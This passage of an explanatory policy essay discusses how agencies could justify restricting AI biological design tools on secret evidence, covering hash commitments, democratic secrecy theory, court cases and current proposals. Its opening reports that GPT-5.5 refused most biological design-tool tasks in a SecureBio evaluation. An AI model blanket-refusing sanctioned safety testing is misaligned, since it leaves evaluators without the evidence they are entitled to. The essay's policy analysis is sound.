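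SecureBio also tested how well GPT-5.5 could operate biological design tools. The model refused so often on most tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions. The test also measured the model's skill, not how dangerous the tools were. For a design tool, the equivalent of a score would be the number of designs testers requested, the share graders judged likely to work, and the same share for older software. An agency could publish those figures without describing any of the designs.

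### A fingerprint of a secret report

Some results may be too dangerous to publish for years. The agency can still publish a cryptographic commitment to them, which keeps the results secret but prevents the agency from swapping them for different ones later.

The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. NIST publishes the standard for SHA-256, a common hash function whose fingerprints are always 64 characters long. The SHA-256 fingerprint of the text "abc" begins with ba7816bf, and changing one letter gives a very different fingerprint. Cryptographers know of no practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

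Before an agency tests a design tool, it writes down its plan, including the tasks, the answer key, the baseline, the number of designs and the threshold for concern. It adds a long random number to the file and computes the file's fingerprint. It then publishes the fingerprint somewhere it cannot edit later, such as a printed newspaper or the archives of several universities.

The random number stops people from working out the contents by guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that a file contained only a sentence like "The threshold is 10 points" could replace the 10 with every number from 1 to 100, compute the fingerprint of each version, and look for a match.

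After the test, the agency publishes a fingerprint of the raw results before anyone compares them with the threshold. It publishes another for the final report when it announces its finding. Later it gives the files and their random numbers to the public, or privately to a court or a cleared panel. The recipient recomputes the fingerprints, which takes seconds on a laptop. If they match the published ones, the files are identical to the originals.

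The agency should make a separate fingerprint, with its own random number, for each part of the record. It could then reveal the threshold and the number of designs immediately while keeping the tasks secret. Readers could confirm that the threshold matched the original plan without seeing the rest of the record.

### What a fingerprint proves

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the file since the agency published the fingerprint. It does not prove that the test was sound, because a plan with a bad task and a wrong answer key can also match its fingerprint.

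The fingerprint also does not prove that the agency wrote the plan before it ran the test. Officials could try the tool in private, choose a threshold that it would exceed, and only then publish the plan's fingerprint. The best protection is to publish the fingerprint before the agency has access to the tool. For an openly released tool, that usually means before the release date.

A dishonest agency could also publish the fingerprints of 20 plans and later reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, the agency would have to number its fingerprints publicly and eventually account for all of them. Officials could also refuse to reveal a file or say they had lost the random number. The agency could guard against this by leaving a copy of everything with a court or a national archive at the start.

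Scientists already do something similar when they publicly register a statistical plan in advance, as the investigators did in the laboratory trial with beginners. A fingerprint would take almost no effort and would give an agency some of the same credibility for a plan it could not publish. There is no well-known case of an agency doing this for a biological design tool.

### When to open the envelope

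The natural time for the Microsoft team to tell the industry was when the fix was ready. An agency that finds a danger in an open design tool may never have a fix to wait for, because nobody can repair downloaded copies, so if it promises to publish when doing so is safe, it may never publish.

It could instead set a date for someone who did not run the test to review the decision. It could also list events that would bring the review forward, such as an update to DNA screening that removes the danger, or a journal publishing the same finding.

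Short publication delays are much more useful to scientists than long ones. Diggans pointed out that the design tools in Microsoft's study were two years old by the time of the podcast, and he wanted someone to repeat the work every six months. If an agency restricts a tool now and opens its records in ten years, historians will find out whether the agency was right, but the biologists who needed the tool will have moved on to other work.

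### The four methods compared

An agency could use several of these methods on the same tool. It could publish overall scores and a test on harmless proteins straight away, give approved researchers the more sensitive data, and publish fingerprints of the rest.

| Method | What an outsider can verify | What they must still take on trust | Cost | Used for a design tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe proxies | Whether the tool can do a harmless version of the task, by repeating the test | That the dangerous protein is about as hard to redesign | High, because laboratory work is slow and needs skill | Yes, by Ikonomova and colleagues |
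| Managed access to data | The data and analysis, if the custodian approves the request | That the data is complete; people without access must also trust those who have it | Moderate: a custodian, a review committee and permanent funding, with some risk of leaks | Yes, by Wittmann and colleagues, in a study of DNA screening |
| Aggregate reports | Whether the published scores, baselines and sample sizes support the conclusion | That the questions and grading were sound | Low once the test is complete | Only indirectly; SecureBio tested how well an AI agent could operate such tools |
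| Commitments and delayed release | That nobody has changed the record, once the agency opens it | That the test was sound, that the plan came first, and that the agency will open the record | Very low for the fingerprint, but scientists may wait years for the evidence | Delayed release, yes, in Microsoft's study; no well-known case of a fingerprint |

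## What law and democratic principle require

Even an agency that used all four methods would have to withhold some evidence, and the government might still want to restrict a tool because of that evidence. Such a restriction can be correct without being legitimate. The United States was right about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, for example, but it gave the public little reason to believe the accusation. A rule is legitimate if the way the government made it and the ways people can challenge it give them reason to accept it, even when they think it is mistaken.

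### Secrets the public has agreed to

The best-known defence of secrecy in a democracy is *Democratic Secrecy*, a 1999 article by the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson. Voters cannot hold officials to account without information, but some policies that voters want would fail if everyone knew the details. Thompson's answer, which Mokrosinska (2018) discusses in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, was "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The government may keep a secret if it is open about the decision to keep it and the public can debate that decision. Voters can approve the use of unmarked police cars, for instance, without knowing which cars they are.

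Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already proposed a test for acceptable secrets. The government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that the details are secret. Citizens must also be able to debate the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards.

A legislature could meet this test by passing a law that lets an agency restrict a biological design tool without publishing all of its evidence. Legislators would debate in public which dangers justify a restriction, who checks the evidence and when the agency has to open its records. They would not need to see the test questions. American practice falls well short of this standard. The public learned from unnamed sources that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, and the government keeps even the procedure secret under its testing framework.

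Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, uses a distinction between shallow secrets, which people know exist, and deep secrets, which they do not. She argues that a democratic government can have the authority to keep a shallow secret but not a deep one. When a government classifies a document, it instructs people not to look for it or reveal it, and nobody can follow an instruction they have never heard of. If the government restricts a tool and says that its evidence is classified, the evidence is a shallow secret. If officials quietly persuade a university to withdraw a tool and nobody else learns that the officials tested it, the finding is a deep secret.

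*Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that a government cannot justify secrecy just by showing that it is necessary. If officials may set accountability aside once a danger passes a certain threshold, each unforeseen danger gives them a reason to lower the threshold, until it no longer limits them. This is a serious problem for AI, where new models regularly do things that few people expected.

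Mokrosinska allows that people may later be glad that officials broke the rules in an emergency. She calls this vindication, a term she borrows from David Owen. Because vindication comes only afterwards, officials cannot claim it as authority to act. A government that expects to restrict a design tool at short notice therefore has good reason to get the legislature's permission before an emergency.

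### Overseers who depend on officials

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that Thompson's approach can control officials who want to abuse it. Explaining why something is secret can reveal too much, so officials also decide how much to explain. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Officials may give only very general reasons, as they did for decades when they refused to reveal even the size of the American intelligence budget.

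Officials can also use secret evidence to win a public argument. When the public learned that the Bush administration was conducting surveillance without warrants, the attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that the programme had been extremely helpful against terrorism but that he could not give examples. People who accept that some information must stay secret cannot reasonably dismiss such a claim just because the evidence for it is secret. Sagar concludes that citizens need either the evidence or reason to be confident that officials have withheld it fairly.

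Legislators and judges are supposed to provide that confidence. But most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about the surveillance from the press. Judges can review an agency's decision to withhold classified information requested under the Freedom of Information Act, but they nearly always defer to the agency. Sagar argues that giving overseers better access would solve only part of the problem, because the public cannot see whether they use it well. A committee might protect the president if his party controls it, or use what it learns against him if his opponents do.

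Sagar is probably too pessimistic about reform. Aftergood (2014), in a review of Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks*, points to a panel inside the executive branch that hears appeals against classification decisions. Between 1996 and 2012, the panel overturned the agency's decision completely in 27 per cent of the cases it reviewed and partly in another 41 per cent. Officials therefore sometimes overrule other officials without a leak or a scandal, although these rates may not hold for all classified information, because the panel reviewed only decisions that somebody had thought worth appealing.

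In the book, Sagar argues that people learn of hidden wrongdoing mainly through leaks. He would excuse a leak that reveals an abuse of power, rests on clear evidence, does not threaten public safety disproportionately, is as limited as possible and is made publicly. A tester who leaked a working method for designing a toxin would fail the safety condition, but one who revealed only that officials had lowered the threshold after seeing a tool's scores might meet all five. Even so, relying on someone to risk prison to report a changed threshold is a poor way to protect scientists.

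Sagar was writing about government intelligence work. Reviewers of a biological design tool can often run it themselves, so they depend less on what officials choose to show them.

### Rules for a whole field

An American agency that wants to bind everyone in a field normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. The leading case on secret data, *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), concerned an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that limited new cement plants to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material. According to ELR's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the EPA did not give manufacturers the test results and methods early enough for them to comment. The federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency should not base a rule on crucial data that only it has seen.

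The manufacturers' objections, described in the ruling on Justia's website, resemble those biologists might raise about a test of a design tool. At one plant, the EPA had relied on a single successful test, which measured 0.20 pounds. An engineer calculated that two of the tester's figures could not both be right and that the true amount was about 0.40 pounds, well over the limit. The judges said they were not competent to decide whether he was correct, but they told the EPA to answer him.

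The EPA had also set a limit on how much light the smoke could block, which inspectors would judge by eye. In an earlier government test, six trained inspectors had looked at a plume that blocked no light. All six thought it blocked some, and three put it above 20 per cent, twice the EPA's limit for cement plants. At least half would therefore have reported a clean plant for breaking the rule. The judges wanted the EPA to show that inspectors could measure such low levels accurately, though they did not think the test settled the matter.

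The court sent the standards back to the EPA without requiring it to suspend them. The EPA later loosened the smoke limit to 20 per cent but kept the dust limit, and in 1975 the court upheld the revised standards. Disclosure had led the agency to correct one part of its rule and defend the other. A court could likewise leave a restriction on design tools in force while the agency answered its critics.

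Courts may not keep enforcing this principle. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the same court ruled that the communications regulator could not rely on technical studies while hiding parts of them. But Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now on the Supreme Court, wrote separately that the Portland Cement principle had no basis in the text of the law on rulemaking. Neither case involved classified evidence, so a government could also argue that the principle does not cover such evidence.

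### Exemptions from public rulemaking

The government may be able to avoid public comment, because Congress exempted rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Courts have often read the foreign affairs exemption narrowly, and a rule for every American biology laboratory would be hard to fit within it. But in March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of data and technology across the border counted as a foreign affairs function. If judges accepted that, the government could use the exemption for a rule that kept foreigners from downloading a design tool.

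Export controls give the government a clearer way to restrict a tool. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can restrict exports without the usual public comment or most court review, although it must take comment when it identifies emerging technologies to control. In January 2025 the department restricted exports of certain laboratory instruments, partly because they could produce data for training biological design tools. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the department accepted comments afterwards. Export controls generally do not cover software that is already freely available to the public, so they would be much more useful against an unreleased tool than against one that anyone can download.

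Congress also exempted rules about grants. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, promised in 1971 to take comments on its grant rules anyway, but withdrew the promise in 2025. It can now impose many conditions on biology grants without first publishing its evidence. Universities are formally free to refuse the money, but many laboratories would have to close without it.

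The British government has no general duty to consult before making a rule. If it does consult, the courts require it to give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Moseley* (2014), a case about local taxes. A consultation that said only that secret tests had found design tools dangerous might fail that requirement.

### Orders against a named party

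A developer whose tool the government singles out has different rights. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed President Obama's order that Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, give up wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. The court ruled that before losing its property, the company was entitled to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to reply, but not to the classified evidence.

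This would help the developer of a design tool if an agency had kept its test private by choice or by contract, but the developer might learn almost nothing if the whole test was classified. American courts have sometimes gone further. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), the same court upheld the freezing of a charity's assets over alleged links to terrorism, even though the charity could not see the classified part of the evidence.

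Courts sometimes choose not to rely on secret evidence. In 2024, after classified briefings, Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. When TikTok challenged the law, the government gave the judges classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not read. The appeals court upheld the law in December 2024 and the Supreme Court did the same the following month, each using only the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this and warned that secret evidence in court raises obvious constitutional concerns.

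The judges found that a detailed public account of what the Chinese government could do with data about Americans was enough. They did not need the secret evidence, so they did not rule that such evidence is always unacceptable. They also did not require the government to prove that China had already misused the app. An agency might defend a restriction on a design tool similarly, by publishing a test on harmless proteins and explaining why a dangerous version of the task would be about as easy.

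### The European right to the gist

European judges have sometimes demanded more. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered control orders, which placed terrorism suspects under long curfews and other restrictions. Lawyers with security clearance could see the secret evidence and argue for the suspects, but they generally could not discuss it with them. The judges ruled that each suspect had to know enough about the allegations, often called the gist, to give his lawyer effective instructions. If the government would not disclose the gist, it could not rely on the secret evidence, however convincing.

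The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in *Kadi II* (2013). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, over alleged links to al-Qaeda. The court ruled that the authorities had to tell him their reasons and support at least one of them with evidence. If some evidence was too sensitive to show him, judges could examine it and consider whether he should get a summary. The court would ignore any evidence the authorities refused to show the judges. It found that none of the reasons justified freezing his assets.

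Suppose a government restricts a named protein design tool because, after extra training, it redesigned a certain class of protein much better than older software. Under the American rule in *Ralls*, the government could withhold all of this from the developer if it was classified. If the European cases applied, it would have to disclose its reason in roughly the detail given here, though probably not the protein, the designs or the training method. The developer could then reply that the older software was badly configured, or that the extra training would cost millions of pounds.

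These rights have limits. In *Tariq* (2011), Britain's Supreme Court ruled that an immigration official who had lost his security clearance was not automatically entitled to the gist of the secret evidence, because his liberty was not at stake. A court might think losing the right to distribute software is more like losing a clearance than living under a curfew.

These rights also belong only to the people the government singles out. The US Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic* (1915), a dispute over a general increase in Denver's property valuations, that a measure affecting many people does not entitle each of them to a hearing. If a government restricted one tool, its developer might have a claim, but the thousands of biologists who use it probably would not. If it restricted every tool of that type, it would affect more scientists, yet even the developers might lose that claim and have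 to rely on the rules about public comment.

### Reagan's directive on fundamental research

American scientists often appeal to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan adopted in September 1985 after years of argument over whether open publication was helping the Soviet Union. Reagan decided that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research meant basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial development and other work that they ordinarily keep private. If national security required control over federally funded research of this kind, the government was to classify it. Otherwise officials could restrict it only if a statute allowed them to.

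The directive protects a whole field, unlike the court cases, which concern named parties. Under it, classifying a government test of a design tool does not classify the tool itself. President Obama's 2009 order on classification covered only information that the government owned, produced or controlled, so officials could not simply have classified a model that a university had built independently and released.

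But NSDD-189 offers only weak protection, because it is a presidential policy that a later president can change, Congress can override by statute, and scientists cannot easily enforce in court. It does not cover privately funded work. Reagan's directive also concerns scientific information, and it is debatable whether a trained model is a research result, like a paper, or a product, like a laboratory instrument. The answer may differ between a model's published description and its weights.

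### The restrictions now proposed

So far, none of the main American proposals depends on a secret finding. Pannu, the Johns Hopkins researcher, asked Congress to let CAISI define a narrow class of risky biological models. She wanted the centre to review its definitions at least every six months and to develop tests for use before developers build or release a model. She suggested that if someone created a general model for designing working viruses, the rules might require the developer to keep the model's code or weights private.

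Pannu's public evidence was a set of studies in which models designed the outer shells of viruses, forecast how pathogens would evolve, helped sequences evade DNA screening and produced genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists made some of those bacteriophages in the laboratory, and they worked. This is good evidence that the models have powerful abilities, though some of it comes from the models' developers. The studies do not show how much any model would help an attacker. Pannu told Congress that experts had no comprehensive shared understanding of which abilities were dangerous or how to test for them.

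That is a reasonable case for paying CAISI to develop the tests, but a weaker one for letting it restrict particular tools before the tests exist. Pannu did not ask Congress to make the centre publish its results. If Congress let the centre restrict tools without requiring it to publish, biologists might soon be bound by a secret finding for the first time.

The proposal for access rules has broader support. More than 100 researchers endorsed it in *Science* in February 2026, according to Newsmax. They want governments to limit access to a narrow category of new and sensitive pathogen data, much as governments already limit access to health records. Pannu and her colleagues have drafted five levels of control, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. Researchers using the most sensitive data would work in secure computing environments.

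Supporters can cite public experiments here, including the comparison in which ESM3 became worse at a viral task without certain viral sequences. They also cite experience with medical data, which shows that controlled access and good research can coexist but is not evidence of how dangerous pathogen data is. The rest of the argument is precautionary. Pannu told Axios that experts had repeatedly failed to predict what AI would be able to do, and that it was worth trying to prevent the worst case even without knowing when it might come. The restriction is narrow, but it could exclude scientists at poorer institutions or in poorer countries, and its supporters want governments to prevent that.

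RAND published the broadest plan in August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that the plan's nine measures are meant to manage access to dangerous information, keep attackers from getting materials, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. They include protecting some biological tools and data sets, with different levels of access for the most sensitive data. Steph Guerra, the plan's lead author, said no single measure would be reliable enough alone.

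RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026) focuses on events at least ten times as deadly as COVID-19. On the podcast about the paper, Guerra put confirmed deaths from COVID-19 at about 7 million and deaths from the 1918 flu at 50 to 100 million. The 1918 flu shows that such a pandemic is possible, but it was natural, so it is not evidence that AI makes one more likely. The podcast's main example for that claim was again AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria.

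Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She may know of results from her time at NIST that the public has not seen, but outsiders cannot tell whether that experience makes her more or less worried. Her public statement supports preparing restrictions now but gives no reason to think any particular design tool is already too dangerous to release.

### From voluntary screening to publication bans

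These proposals range from mild to severe, and a fair demand for evidence depends on how much a restriction would cost the people it binds. Defenders of secrecy and scientists who want public evidence have not set out their demands for each type of restriction, but their arguments imply roughly the following:

| Restriction, mildest first | What defenders of secrecy could disclose | What scientists who want evidence would ask for | Where they could agree |
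|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary screening or testing | A general warning about the kind of misuse | The overall scores, if officials cite a test | People need to know what to look for |
| Funding conditions | Which research the conditions cover, and the general reason | The scores, baseline and threshold of any test behind them | Scientists must be able to tell whether the conditions apply to them |
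| Access rules for sensitive data | The types of data covered, and an outline of the danger | Evidence that the data makes models more dangerous, and an appeal for rejected applicants | Most data should stay open |
| Licences or compulsory tests before release | The developer's own result, with the details going to a cleared panel | A threshold published in advance, and a harmless version of the test that others can repeat | The developer should learn the result and be able to reply |
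| A ban on publishing a tool | The gist to the developer, and the full evidence to a court | Public evidence strong enough to justify the ban by itself | A court should see all the evidence, including results that count against the ban |

The two sides nearly agree about voluntary measures. A DNA supplier who doubts a government warning can look into it without breaking any law. Funding conditions are harder to classify. Nobody has to take the money, but for a university laboratory the conditions can have the same effect as a licence.

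The disagreement is widest over licences and bans. Scientists want more evidence for more severe restrictions, but governments would use the most severe restrictions on the most dangerous tools, and evidence about those tools is the most hazardous to publish. Both positions are reasonable. A developer can at least contest a licensing decision, whereas a ban on publication can prevent other scientists from examining the tool and discovering whether the government was wrong.

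A ban would also raise questions about free speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though courts have not settled whether it protects a model's weights. American judges rarely allow the government to stop a publication in advance. Other governments may have more freedom to do this. The Dutch government, for example, made Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised bird flu paper to *Science*.

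The closest American precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had put together without access to classified documents. The government gave the judge secret statements about the danger. The magazine's lawyers got clearances and could read the statements. The writer and editors refused clearances because they would have had to promise secrecy, so the lawyers could not discuss the evidence freely with them. The judge temporarily banned the article. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.
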